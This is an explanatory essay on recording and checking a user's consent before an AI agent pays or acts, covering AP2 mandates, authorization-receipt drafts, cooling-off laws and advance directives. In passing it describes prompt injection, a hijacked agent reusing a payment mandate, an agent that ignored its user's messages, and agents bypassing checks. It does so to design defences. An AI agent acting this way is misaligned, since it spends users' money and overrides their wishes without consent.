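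A *digital signature* shows who approved a record. Mara's phone computes the signature from the record and a private key that never leaves the phone. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly this record. If someone changes $5,000 to $5,150, the old signature fails this check, and they can't make a valid new one without her private key.

In a *tamper-evident log*, each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) points out that the chain alone does not reveal whether someone has removed the latest entries or shown different versions to different people. An independent party should therefore regularly save a copy of the latest hash.

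### How AP2 works

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules for purchases by AI agents. The FIDO Alliance is an industry body that sets standards for secure logins. Its chief technology officer, Kaushik, says Google has since contributed AP2 to the alliance for standardization. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a related format for proving what a user approved.

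AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in text that a model reads. It therefore treats every agent, including Mara's, as a potential attacker. A language model may choose the house, but AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all checks to run in deterministic code, ordinary software that always gives the same answer for the same input.

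If Mara is there to approve the purchase, it goes like this:

1. The agent puts the booking together, and the merchant (here, the booking site) signs an offer with the details.
2. The agent drafts two *mandates*, which become consent records once signed. The checkout mandate covers what Mara is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Both contain the hash of the signed offer, so nobody can use her payment approval for another purchase.
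3. A *trusted surface* shows her the purchase. This is a screen that all parties trust, for instance in her bank's app, and a language model must not run it.
4. Mara confirms, for example with a face scan, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The company that holds her card details checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with its latest offer, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same offer.
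7. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt, even if they refuse the purchase.

The merchant's signature protects Mara from her own agent. If the model misreads the price or invents a refund policy, the trusted surface can still show her the terms the merchant signed.

But it can only show what the merchant put in the offer, and AP2 leaves the offer's contents to other standards. One of these is the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), and its *AP2 Mandates Extension* explains how to use the two together. UCP requires prices and items, but refund policies are optional, and a merchant can just link to them. For a non-refundable booking, the agent's developer should make the agent require the refund terms and stop if the merchant doesn't supply them.

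The signature may not be Mara's either. In one arrangement, a bank or another trusted issuer gives her a credential, and she signs with the credential's key. In the other, the company behind the agent asks for her consent on its own screen and signs with its own key. The merchant then has to trust that company, because the signature shows only that the company vouched for her consent. A signature made with a key on Mara's own device is better evidence, especially if she later has a dispute with the company.

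AP2 also notes that an ordinary checkout page can often replace this procedure when the person approves the final purchase. Mara's agent could fill in the booking form and let her press the site's "Pay" button herself. This may be the best choice for a single $5,000 payment, and it works on sites that don't support AP2.

### Signing limits instead of a purchase

AP2 has a second mode for purchases that the person won't be there to approve, such as concert tickets that could go on sale at any time. The agent first repeats back what it thinks the person wants. The person then signs *open* mandates, which set limits on the purchase and name the agent's key. When the agent finds something suitable, it uses that key to sign *closed* mandates for that exact purchase. The merchant and the payment companies receive both kinds and check that the purchase is within the limits. If the merchant isn't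 sure what the person wants, it can require them to come back and confirm.

The two modes give different evidence. If Mara approves the final purchase, the record shows that she agreed to this house at this price. If she signs "any of these three houses, up to $6,000", the record shows only that she agreed to those limits, which allow a price of $5,150. As with any instruction given in advance, the limits may no longer match what she wants when the agent acts on them.

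Mara can also sign only limits that the format can express. AP2's built-in limits cover merchants, items, amounts, a total budget, cards, payment dates and how often the agent may pay, but not refund terms. To sign "only if I can cancel", she would need a new type of limit that the merchant also supports, because software must treat the check as failed when it encounters an unknown limit. That is the right default, but it means more detailed consent will often lead to a refusal.

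Version 0.2 of AP2 defines the limit on a payment in cents. One example correctly writes $200 as 20000, but another gives a maximum of 100.50. A program that mixed up the units could turn Mara's $6,000 limit into $60 or $600,000. The trusted surface should therefore calculate the amount it displays from the data she is about to sign.

Enforcing single use is a bigger weakness in this mode. AP2 tells the agent not to use an open mandate for a second purchase unless it has received a signed rejection of the first. This relies largely on the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. The payment companies may reject overlapping purchases, but they don't have to. If a hijacked agent used Mara's $6,000 mandate at two sites and nobody tracked its use, she could lose $12,000. The company that holds her card details should keep its own record of when the mandate is used.

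### Proposals for other kinds of act

AP2 is for payments, so it doesn't cover deleting files or sending emails. Two internet drafts from 2026, one by Nelson and one by Schrock, are more general. An internet draft is a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Both are individual proposals, not adopted standards, and each author works for a company with a stake in the format. Nelson's draft expires on December 15, 2026, and Schrock's on February 17, 2027, unless newer versions replace them.

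In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) proposes a receipt that covers one exact act. In his example, an agent wants to release a $2.4 million bank transfer, which needs two approvers. Each has 15 minutes to sign the hash of the full transfer details, preferably with a key that works only after a fingerprint scan or PIN. The agent can't approve its own request. An approver who refuses also signs the refusal, so, unlike in Yue's case, a "no" leaves evidence as strong as a "yes".

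Software that checks the evidence before the act can return "satisfied", "refuse" or "indeterminate". It returns "indeterminate" when it can't find out something it needs, for instance because the list of revoked keys is offline, and this result never counts as approval. Schrock also insists that a receipt is evidence of approval and does not itself authorize anything. The system that carries out the act must still apply its own current rules.

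Nelson proposes a receipt that covers a whole task. The user signs a list of allowed operations, a list of prohibitions that the developer can't override, and a time window. The receipt also contains a hash of the developer's instructions to the agent. Before each action, software runs up to 15 checks, starting with whether the user has revoked the receipt. If the developer has changed the instructions since the user signed, the hash no longer matches and the agent must stop. This protects users from a developer who changes the agent's purpose without telling them, but correcting a typo in the instructions would also invalidate every existing receipt.

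Schrock's design suits Mara's payment better than Nelson's. Nelson's format describes each allowed action by an operation and a resource, with no standard field for an amount, so permission to "pay for the lake house" would cover $5,150 as well as $5,000 unless the developer included the price some other way. Nelson's design is better suited to the searches and messages that come before the payment, where asking about each step would be a nuisance.

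Neither draft is finished. In Nelson's explanation, the check against reuse blocks only simultaneous uses of a receipt, but in his pseudocode it blocks any second use in the same session. Schrock lists three required mechanisms that his software doesn't yet implement, including the rule that a delegate can't exceed the delegator's authority.

#### A stricter profile for high-risk actions

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the time between approval and act. It proposes that the agent must fix every relevant parameter before anyone decides on the action. If the amount or the recipient changes afterwards, the action counts as new and needs a new decision.

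An approved action can then receive a *grant*, which lets the agent take the action once. When the agent tries to use the grant, the system rechecks the conditions, including whether the rules and the evidence are unchanged. The grant ends permanently when it is used, is revoked or expires. The final check, the change of the grant's status to "used" and the act itself must happen as a single step, so that nothing can change in between.

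In a test with simulated transfers, Wu and colleagues made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant, and repeated this 100 times. Exactly one attempt succeeded each time. This shows that software can follow the rule, but they kept the grants in one program's memory. A real payment involves several companies' systems, which makes it much harder to do everything in a single step.

The strictness also means that a trivial change can invalidate consent, because the recorded circumstances must be identical when the agent uses the grant. If Mara's record included the number of people viewing the house, one more visitor would invalidate her consent. Developers should record only circumstances that could change the decision, or people will soon be asked the same questions repeatedly for no reason.

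### Running the check on Mara's booking

At 2:40 p.m. the agent is ready to pay. It asks the site for the latest offer, and the owner has raised the price.

| Check | Consent record | At 2:40 p.m. | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Not revoked | Not revoked | Pass |
| Expiry | 3:05 p.m. | 2:40 p.m. | Pass |
| Single use | Unused | Unused | Pass |
| House and dates | Lake house, July 10–17 | Same | Pass |
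| Refund terms | No refund | Same | Pass |
| Price | $5,000 | $5,150 | **Fail** |
| Hash of the offer | 3fa8… | b07d… | **Fail** |

One failed check is enough, so the agent doesn't pay. If it tried to, a merchant that follows AP2 would reject the mandate because it belongs to a different offer, and UCP has an error code for this case. The agent should tell Mara that the price has gone up by $150 and ask her again.

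The agent should not accept the 3% increase on its own, even though Mara would probably say yes, because the increase affects her choice between the two houses. At $5,000, the lake house was cheaper on average than the refundable one at $5,600 as long as her chance of canceling was below about 11%. At $5,150, that threshold falls to about 8% (1 − 5,150/5,600). With her father's operation still unscheduled, the extra $150 could reasonably change her mind.

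A price drop to $4,900 would also fail the check, which seems silly. Mara could avoid this by agreeing to pay "at most $5,000" with everything else fixed. The software should still compare the other terms, since a lower price may mean six nights instead of seven.

The site also needs to check the price at the moment it charges her. If the agent checks at 2:40:00 and the site charges her at 2:40:05, the price could change in between. On sites that don't support mandates, the developer could pay with a single-use card number capped at $5,000, so the card company declines anything higher.

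The connection may also fail, so that the agent sends the payment but gets no reply. If it tries again, Mara may pay twice, a total of $10,000 for one house. If the consent record is single-use, the site can recognize its number, 7731, and refuse the second payment. The agent should find out what happened to the first attempt before it does anything else.

This system works only if the agent can't get around the check. Schrock distinguishes three setups. The strongest puts the check in the system that carries out the act, such as the bank or the file store. A weaker one puts it between the agent and its passwords, where it can stop the agent's mistakes, but whoever runs the software can bypass it. In the weakest, the act goes ahead regardless, and the receipt is only for auditors. The draft requires each receipt to state which setup it comes from, though Schrock's own software doesn't do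 this yet.

### The surgical time-out

Surgical teams do a similar last check, called a *time-out*. Just before the first cut, they pause and confirm the patient, the site and the procedure aloud. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has required this since 2004. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist includes it along with other checks, such as whether the patient has received antibiotics.

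*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported early results for the whole checklist at eight hospitals around the world, comparing 3,733 patients before its introduction with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no separate control group, so other improvements at the same time may explain part of the change.

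Later results were mixed. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. In contrast, Haugen and colleagues (2015) reported that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in a randomized trial at two Norwegian hospitals.

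One explanation for the difference is that hospitals can adopt a checklist without really using it. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher, argued in an editorial that this had probably happened in Ontario. That is plausible, but the same argument could be used to explain away any negative result.

These studies also provide almost no evidence on whether confirming the patient and site works. Kwaan and colleagues estimated in 2006 that surgeons operate on the wrong site about once in 113,000 non-spinal operations. At that rate, you would expect fewer than 0.1 cases in the eight-hospital study and about two in the Ontario study. The measured benefits must come from other things, such as better use of antibiotics or better teamwork.

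More direct evidence comes from a review of 107 wrong-site procedures that Colorado doctors had reported to their insurer. Stahel and colleagues (2010) found that the lack of a time-out had contributed to 72% of them. This suggests that the check helps when people do it, although the data would not include cases that a time-out prevented.

Agents have an advantage over surgical teams, who may recite the comparison from habit. Software can compare Mara's record with the current offer every time and has to involve her only when something has changed. But it can compare only what is in the record, whereas a nurse may notice that the patient looks confused.

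### Taking consent back

Now suppose Mara learns at 2:30 p.m. that her father's operation is on July 12 and taps "Cancel". Her own agent stops, but it may already have passed the booking and a copy of the mandate to another company's agent, and the payment company may have issued a token.

Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop where 30 experts discussed such problems. They warn that a revocation may not reach every agent in a chain, so another agent may go on acting as if the person still consented. Revoking consent also can't undo some effects. For example, an agent that tries to book a restaurant may give the user's address to one provider, fail to get a table and move on to the next, while the first provider still has the address.

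An expiry time limits the damage even if the message never arrives. In AP2's examples, open mandates last one hour. AP2 also recommends that agents let people manage their active mandates, but managing them through external trusted surfaces, such as a bank's app, is beyond its scope. That is a serious gap if the agent itself goes wrong, as Yue's did when it ignored her messages.

Whoever carries out a large or irreversible act should first look up the record's current status, because the signature remains mathematically valid even after Mara cancels. Nelson lets the user mark a receipt so that software must refuse the receipt if it can't check online for revocation. An outage at the status service would then block the payment, and Mara might lose the house, but she would still have her $5,000.

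The cancellation can also arrive at the same moment as the payment. Wu and colleagues require one authoritative order of events, so whichever comes first takes effect and the other fails. After Mara taps the button, her app should therefore wait for an answer before displaying "Canceled". It should also tell her which agents and services have confirmed that they stopped and which have not replied.

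### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with access to Mara's key signed certain data. Under AP2, mandates that pass its checks also count as evidence of what the user saw. Schrock is rightly more careful. He considers the gravest risk in his protocol to be a person signing one act while the screen describes another. His draft requires the signing software to generate the description from the data it is about to sign. For very valuable acts, it also requires a second screen from an independent source. Even then, a compromised phone could show Mara a false price.

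A signature also does not show that the signer understood what she saw. If Anthropic's testers had digitally signed each of the 910 dangerous commands they approved, every signature would have been valid. Asking the testers a better question might have prevented these approvals, but stronger cryptography would not have.

Mara may also have signed under pressure from a relative beside her or a countdown clock on the screen. The record can preserve a few relevant facts, such as whether there was a countdown, how long the message was open, and how she answered a question about the refund. These could matter if she later says she never really agreed and someone has to decide who bears the loss. Her answer about the refund is the most useful of them, because a message might stay open for ten minutes only because she had put her phone down.

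## Setting a waiting period

Mara's signature can be valid even if she tapped the button in a rush because she was excited about the lake. A waiting period gives her time to reconsider. Lawmakers use two designs. A *delay* postpones the act until the wait is over. A *right of withdrawal* lets the act go ahead but allows the person to undo it for some days afterwards.

For ordinary purchases, a right of withdrawal is usually more convenient than a waiting period, because the buyer gets the product immediately and can still return it. But withdrawing consent to a deletion is useless once the files are gone, so for an irreversible action the waiting period has to come before the action.

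A right of withdrawal works like a free-cancellation period, so an agent can treat the contract as reversible only until that right expires. The agent should tell Mara the deadline and remind her before it passes.

### Four rules and their exceptions

| Rule | Length | What happens during the wait | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US door-to-door sales | 3 business days | The sale stands, but the buyer can cancel | A buyer who contacted the seller can waive the right in a handwritten statement |
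| US loans secured on the borrower's home | 3 business days | The borrower has signed, but the lender may not pay out the money | The borrower can waive the right in a signed statement |
| EU online and doorstep sales | 14 days | The contract stands, but the consumer can withdraw | Urgent repairs that the consumer asked for are exempt |
| Federally funded sterilization in the US | At least 30 days, at most 180 | No operation | 72 hours for premature delivery or emergency abdominal surgery |

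The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote the door-to-door rule in the early 1970s to protect people from salespeople who would not leave. According to eCFR's *The Rule*, the seller must tell the buyer aloud about the right to cancel, provide two copies of a cancellation form, and refund the buyer within ten business days of a cancellation. The seller also may not transfer the buyer's debt to a finance company before midnight on the fifth business day. Without that provision, a buyer who canceled could owe money to a company that did not know about the dispute. According to Lexaris' *16 CFR Part 429*, the rule covers sales of $25 or more at the buyer's home and $130 or more elsewhere.

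The loan rule combines the two designs. The House of Representatives first voted to make lenders disclose the terms three days before the deal, but a conference committee changed this to a right to cancel afterwards (Sovern, 2014, *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*). Under eCFR's *Right of rescission*, the lender still may not release any money, except into escrow, until the three days are over and it is reasonably satisfied that the borrower has not canceled. The three days start only when the borrower has the contract, the notice of the right and all the important disclosures. If the notice or the disclosures never arrive, the right can last up to three years. Loans to buy a home are exempt.

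The EU's Consumer Rights Directive (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2022) gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from a purchase without giving a reason, and they cannot waive this right in advance. The right has many exceptions, including personalized goods and goods that spoil quickly. Consumers also lose it for digital content, such as a film download, if they agree to an immediate start and acknowledge that this ends the right. An agent that ticks the box agreeing to this for Mara gives up her 14 days, so it should treat the tick as irreversible and ask her first.

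De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts* reports that since June 19, 2026, traders who sell to EU consumers through a website or app have also had to offer an online withdrawal function. The legal text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204* requires a prominent button that says "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear and stays available throughout the withdrawal period. The consumer identifies the contract and presses a second button to confirm, and the trader must send an acknowledgment with the date and time. The function makes an existing right to withdraw easier to use but does not create a new one.

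The sterilization rule imposes a simple delay between consent and the procedure. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilized two sisters, Minnie Lee and Mary Alice Relf, who were 14 and 12. Their mother could not read and had marked the consent form with an X. Outcry over this and similar cases led to federal rules, and in 1978 the government set the wait at 30 days. Under eCFR's *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older*, consent also expires after 180 days. According to another section on eCFR, the physician must certify that the wait has passed or state which exception applied.

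A consent record for a delayed act needs the same two limits, an earliest time and an expiry time. Mara's record in the previous section expired an hour after she signed. To give her a day to reconsider, the record must set the earliest payment time a day after she signs and the expiry later than that.

### Whether Mara can cancel afterwards

The US door-to-door rule does not help her. An FTC consumer guide lists sales made entirely online among those the rule doesn't cover.

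The EU directive doesn't help her either. Article 16(l) excludes accommodation for a specific date or period, unless it is for residential purposes. The reason, given in the directive's preamble and quoted in an EU Court of Justice judgment on BAILII, is that when someone reserves a hotel room or holiday cottage, the owner sets capacity aside and may find it difficult to fill after a withdrawal. Her booking therefore need not include the new withdrawal button.

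Some house contracts include free cancellation, but the lake house's doesn't, so any pause must come before the agent pays.

The effect on owners also limits how many free holds an agent should place. Asking one owner to hold a house for a day is a fair request. If an agent places holds on ten houses while Mara thinks it over, nine owners will face the problem the directive was trying to avoid and get nothing in return.

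### How seldom people use a right to cancel

Sovern's research assistants called 1,875 American businesses in 2010, mostly home improvement contractors. Two hundred answered questions, and 155 of those said they gave customers a written notice of a right to cancel, at least 162,546 notices in total. Of these 155 businesses, 35% said that customers never canceled within the three days allowed, and another 29% said that fewer than 1% did. Only 3% reported a cancellation rate of 10% or more.

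Earlier research found much the same. In a 1981 survey for the FTC, none of more than 1,400 consumers reported using the door-to-door rule, although many had bought something it covered. In a second survey that year, executives of direct-selling companies put cancellations within three days at 0.3% of contracts.

These figures could mean that cooling-off rights are useless, or that most buyers are content. The 1981 consumer survey gives some support to the second reading, since 78.3% of buyers were very satisfied. In Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern added that sellers may offer better deals because they know customers can back out. That benefit would not show up in a count of cancellations. His survey also relies on businesses' estimates, and nearly nine in ten of those called did not take part.

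But some people who wanted to cancel apparently didn't. Among the few dissatisfied buyers in 1981 who took no action, 27% said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson. A waiting period is also more useful if it lasts until the person learns something, and about 82% of buyers received the goods only after the three days were over, so they had little new information while they could still cancel.

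Telling people about the right to cancel also seems to matter. Among Sovern's sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said nobody ever canceled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right. One seller said he kept quiet because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". But the sellers chose whether to mention it, and those who did may have differed in other ways, such as having more relaxed refund policies.

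#### An experiment on inertia

Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes an Australian experiment, run as an online survey, in which 759 people made a choice and later had a chance to change it. Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn't work* (2016) reports that none of the participants who had to make contact to switch did so. A second group had to make contact to confirm their choice, and could have switched at that point, but none of them made contact either. When the researchers contacted a third group and asked about their choice, 30% switched.

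The Centre commissioned the study while campaigning for stronger rules on unsolicited sales, and an online survey has much lower stakes than a $5,000 payment. The result of exactly zero in two groups also suggests that participants may not have cared much. Still, the gap between 0% and 30% is large enough to take seriously. If users respond even partly the same way when agents act for them, they will catch few mistakes with a quiet "Cancel" button and many more if they are asked a question at the end of the wait.

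### What a delay before the act can do

The best-known evidence on delays comes from US states that make buyers wait several days between buying a handgun and collecting it. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared changes in deaths across states as these laws were adopted and repealed between 1970 and 2014. It estimated that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7–11%, depending on which other factors it controlled for. A federal law that imposed a temporary wait on some states from 1994 allowed a second test, which supported the homicide result.

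Later studies agree that delays can save lives but differ on which deaths they prevent. In *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018) studied purchase delays from 1990 to 2013. They found that the delays reduced gun suicides by 2–5%, with no significant increase in suicides by other means and no significant effect on homicides. In *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*, Koenig and Schindler (2023) studied the surge in demand for guns after late 2012. Handgun sales rose less in states with delays, and homicide rates there were slightly lower.

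A 17% fall in homicides seems high, since few murderers use a gun they have just bought from a licensed dealer. The effect on suicide is smaller but easier to believe, because suicidal impulses can pass within hours or days, and people who survive an attempt often do not try again. In both cases the delay works without the buyer having to cancel the purchase, because by the time they collect the gun they may no longer want to kill someone or themselves.

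Mara isn't in that state when she books a holiday house, so a wait would probably help her less. The closer comparison is an angry message to her estranged brother that she dictates to the agent at midnight. She may no longer be angry by breakfast, and holding the message overnight would do almost no harm.

#### When waiting blocks the choice

Delays can also stop people from acting on firm decisions. Many women who want to be sterilized plan to have the operation in the hospital just after giving birth, when they already have a bed and often an anesthetic. Medicaid, the US public insurance program that pays for about four in ten births, requires the same 30-day wait. A woman who signs the consent form three weeks before her due date and gives birth on time must leave the hospital without the operation, however long she has wanted it.

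*One-Year Follow-up of Women With Unfulfilled Postpartum Sterilization Requests* (Thurman and Janecek, 2010) found that just under a third of the women who asked for the procedure did not get it. Nearly half of those women became pregnant within a year, about twice the rate among women who had not asked for sterilization. The waiting period is only one reason requests go unfulfilled. Hospitals also run out of operating-room time, and some doctors are reluctant to operate on young women. Borrero, Zite and colleagues (2013) used a model to estimate that a revised Medicaid consent policy would prevent about 29,000 unintended pregnancies a year.

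Privately insured women face no such federal wait, so the burden falls on poorer women. Defenders of the rule reply that these are also the women doctors used to sterilize without real consent. Both points are true, and they make it hard to justify a single fixed period. A thirty-day wait makes little difference to a woman who signs in the fifth month of pregnancy, but a woman who signs in the ninth month may lose her only practical chance to be sterilized.

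### How long to wait

The length of a wait should therefore depend on what another day is likely to achieve and what it costs. Let *h* be the chance that the person withdraws during the next day, given that she has not done so already. *L* is the loss she would avoid by withdrawing, and *c* is the cost of one more day. Another day is worth waiting while

h × L > c

This is the asking rule again, with a day of reflection in place of a question. With L at $5,000 and c at $20, and chances of withdrawal that fall from day to day, it gives:

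| Day | Chance of withdrawal | Expected saving | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $50 | $20 | +$30 |
| 2 | 0.5% | $25 | $20 | +$5 |
| 3 | 0.2% | $10 | $20 | −$10 |

The wait should last two days. The break-even chance is the daily cost of waiting, c, divided by the potential loss, L, which is 0.4% here. For a $50 purchase with the same daily cost, it would be 40%, so the agent should not impose a wait.

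The rule accounts for only the next day, which works if the chance of withdrawal keeps falling but can end the wait too early if important news is coming. Suppose that on day six the hospital will set the date of Mara's father's operation, and there is an 8% chance that this makes her withdraw. If days three to five resemble day three, waiting loses about $10 on each of them, but waiting through day six is worth $380 after its cost. If the house is still available, she should wait for the news.

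L also has to be estimated carefully, because it depends on why Mara withdraws. If she can't travel, she avoids a loss of the full $5,000. If she has found a slightly nicer house, she avoids only the difference in what the two are worth to her. If a day of worrying has put her off a holiday she would have enjoyed, the wait has made her worse off.

The hardest number to find is h. The executives' estimate of 0.3% over three days is about 0.1% a day. At that rate, a one-day wait would have an expected saving of $5, which would not justify the delay. If 30% of people changed their minds when someone asked them again, as in the Australian experiment, one day would save $1,500. Neither figure should be applied directly to Mara, but together they suggest that asking again matters more than whether the wait lasts one day or three. Developers could measure h for their own users by recording when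 people withdraw from each type of act.

#### Mara's wait

The owner is holding the lake house for free until 6 p.m. tomorrow. Waiting until then has little downside for Mara, so her agent should use the hold as the waiting period.

After the hold expires, c goes up. Suppose there is then a 10% chance each day that someone else takes the house, and that losing it would cost her the extra $600 for the other one. This raises c from $20 to $80 a day, which is more than the $25 that a second day saves. The wait should therefore be about one day instead of two, and the agent should ask for her final decision in the early afternoon, with a few hours left on the hold. It could also ask the owner to extend the hold. A second day is worth at most $25 to her, so she shouldn't pay more than that for the extension.

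If the terms get worse during the waiting period, the agent should tell the user and start a new one. Similarly, the three days for a home loan start only with the last important disclosure. The agent doesn't need to start a new waiting period if the only change is a lower price.

### Reminders, cancellation and silence

Mara should learn at the start how long the wait is, what will happen when it ends and how to cancel. She should then get one reminder, late enough that she has had time to think but early enough to cancel. EU law requires a similar reminder for some financial services. If the consumer received the required information less than a day before the contract became binding, the trader must send a reminder of the right to withdraw between one and seven days afterwards.

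More reminders aren't necessarily better. The same EU law lists repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice they have already made among the manipulative practices that member states may target. If Mara cancels, the agent must not ask her every few hours whether she is sure.

Canceling should take no more effort than agreeing did. The American rules are outdated on this point. The FTC still advises buyers to send the cancellation form by certified mail, and the home-loan rule mentions telegrams. The EU's two buttons and dated acknowledgment are a better model. Mara should also be able to cancel without giving the agent a reason or hearing it argue for the house.

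#### What silence should mean

Suppose it is almost 6 p.m. and Mara has not answered the reminder. The agent cannot tell whether she is happy with the booking, in a meeting, or sitting with her father in a hospital.

Existing law treats silence in different ways. If a trader sends someone goods she never ordered, her failure to reply does not count as consent under the EU directive. But a borrower who stays silent for three days gets the loan, because she has already signed a full contract. Harrison proposes a stricter rule for unsolicited sales, under which a contract would lapse unless the customer confirms it 24 to 48 hours after signing. Since 2016, Australia has barred vocational colleges from accepting a student's loan request until two business days after enrollment (WEstjustice, *Knock It Off*, 2017).

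WEstjustice, a community legal center, favors the stricter rule but says the main objection is that it may be "too effective", because people who really want the product may forget to confirm. The Australian experiment strengthens this objection, since nobody in it confirmed without a prompt. Harrison also wants to ban the seller from contacting the buyer during the wait, which would remove the prompt. An agent can solve this problem by asking for confirmation itself, without involving the seller. That works only if the agent's provider earns nothing from the answer, or at least tells Mara what it earns.

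If Mara has only asked for time to think, she has not yet agreed to anything, and her silence is not consent, even if paying would lose her less money on average. She loses $5,000 if the agent wrongly pays and about $600 if it wrongly lets the house go. Paying when she is silent therefore has the lower expected loss as long as the chance that she wants to withdraw is below about 11% (600/5,600).

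So the agent should treat silence as a no, unless Mara has said otherwise beforehand. She can say, "Pay at 5:30 tomorrow unless I cancel." She has then decided on this exact payment, knowing what will happen if she does nothing, and the agent may carry it out. It should still check that the reminder reached her phone, because she was relying on it for the chance to cancel. Permission she gave weeks earlier, for a house she had not seen, is much weaker evidence of what she wants.

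### Emergencies and false urgency

Some acts can't wait a day, such as booking a flight for Mara when she is stranded abroad and needs to leave tonight. The older rules allow for emergencies but make the exception hard to abuse. The home-loan rule requires a dated statement that describes the emergency, signed by everyone entitled to cancel, and it bans printed forms for this statement. Otherwise lenders would include a waiver in the loan papers, and borrowers would sign it with the rest. For the same reason, an agent should not offer a "Skip the wait" button or draft the explanation for Mara. One sentence from her is enough, such as "My flight was canceled and I have to be home tomorrow."

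In an emergency, the sterilization rule shortens the wait to 72 hours but does not remove it. An agent can likewise shorten a one-day wait to ten minutes and require a second confirmation.

Fraudsters also claim emergencies. Suppose the agent receives an email, apparently from the owner, saying that another family wants the house and Mara must transfer the $5,000 to a new account within the hour. A real owner could write most of that message. But the sender gains from haste, and the deadline would leave Mara no time to discover a fraud. The agent should let only Mara shorten a wait, and only for a reason of her own. It should contact the owner through the booking site before acting on the new account details. If the message was real, she may lose the house, but that is a much smaller loss than the $5,000.

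Mara may also come to believe the fraudster and tell the agent in her own words to hurry. A handwritten statement wouldn't protect her, because the fraudster could dictate it over the phone. For a first payment to a new account, the developer could therefore rule out waivers until someone has confirmed the account independently. Similarly, UK law has since October 2024 let banks delay a payment by up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Even that may not be enough, because some fraudsters coach their victims for weeks, and a victim who talks only to the fraudster may be just as convinced after three days. The agent should therefore use the time to check the account and suggest that Mara talk to someone she trusts.

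## Relying on instructions given in advance

A *standing instruction* is permission given in advance for acts the person will not see before they happen. For example, "Book any house by the lake under $6,000" lets the agent book a house Mara has never seen, perhaps months from now. Her circumstances or wishes may have changed by then. "Pay at 5:30 tomorrow unless I cancel" is not a standing instruction, because it applies to one payment she already knows about.

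Doctors face the same problem with advance directives. Patients are typically unconscious or have dementia when the directive takes effect, so doctors can't simply ask them what they want now. An AI agent can usually ask its user, so guessing is harder to justify.

### When an advance decision is binding

Under sections 24 to 26 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult in England or Wales who has capacity can refuse a specified medical treatment in advance. If the refusal is valid and applicable, it has the same effect as a refusal made at the time of treatment. Ruck Keene (2026), in *Advance Decisions*, notes that patients cannot use this procedure to demand a treatment. A request counts only as evidence of what the patient wanted.

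The decision is not *valid* if the patient has since withdrawn it while they had capacity, given someone a power of attorney over the same treatment, or done anything else "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining their fixed decision. In a case from before the Act, a woman had refused blood transfusions as a Jehovah's Witness and later turned to Islam, so she no longer held the belief behind her refusal.

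An advance decision is *applicable* only if it fits the situation. It doesn't apply if the patient can still decide, if the proposed treatment is not the one specified, or if a circumstance the patient specified is missing. It also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something the patient did not anticipate has happened and would have affected the decision.

Patients can refuse most treatments orally. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, they need a signed and witnessed document stating that the refusal applies even if their life is at risk. They can withdraw any refusal orally. If someone asks a court to resolve a doubt, doctors may keep the patient alive in the meantime. But they can't ignore a sound refusal. Ruck Keene describes a hospital trust that paid £45,000 to the family of Brenda Grant, whom it had fed artificially for 22 months against her advance decision.

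The Act sets no expiry date, and adding one can make a decision lapse when the person can no longer renew it. A man known as XB had motor neurone disease and could communicate only by moving his eyes. He refused life support in advance on a form from the internet, which had a box marked "valid until". A professional filled in a date without discussing it with him. By the time a dispute about the form reached court, the date was days away and XB could no longer communicate, so he could not have renewed his decision. The judge found that he had never agreed to a time limit.

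The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)* is a model law for US states. Delaware enacted it in 2024, according to the Cape Gazette's *Five Things to Know About the New Law* (2025), and Utah's version took effect in January 2026. The model law requires no formalities for an instruction about treatment, and a later instruction replaces an earlier one wherever they conflict. People with capacity can revoke an instruction by any act that clearly shows they intend to.

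The model law also lets doctors assume without inquiry that a directive is still in effect, unless they have good cause to doubt it. In *Re AB* (2025), however, an English judge advised doctors to ask family or friends whether anything had happened to undo the decision, because the document can't show that. His approach suits agents better, since software can check the person's later messages and the revocation status in seconds.

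### A tattoo and a signed order

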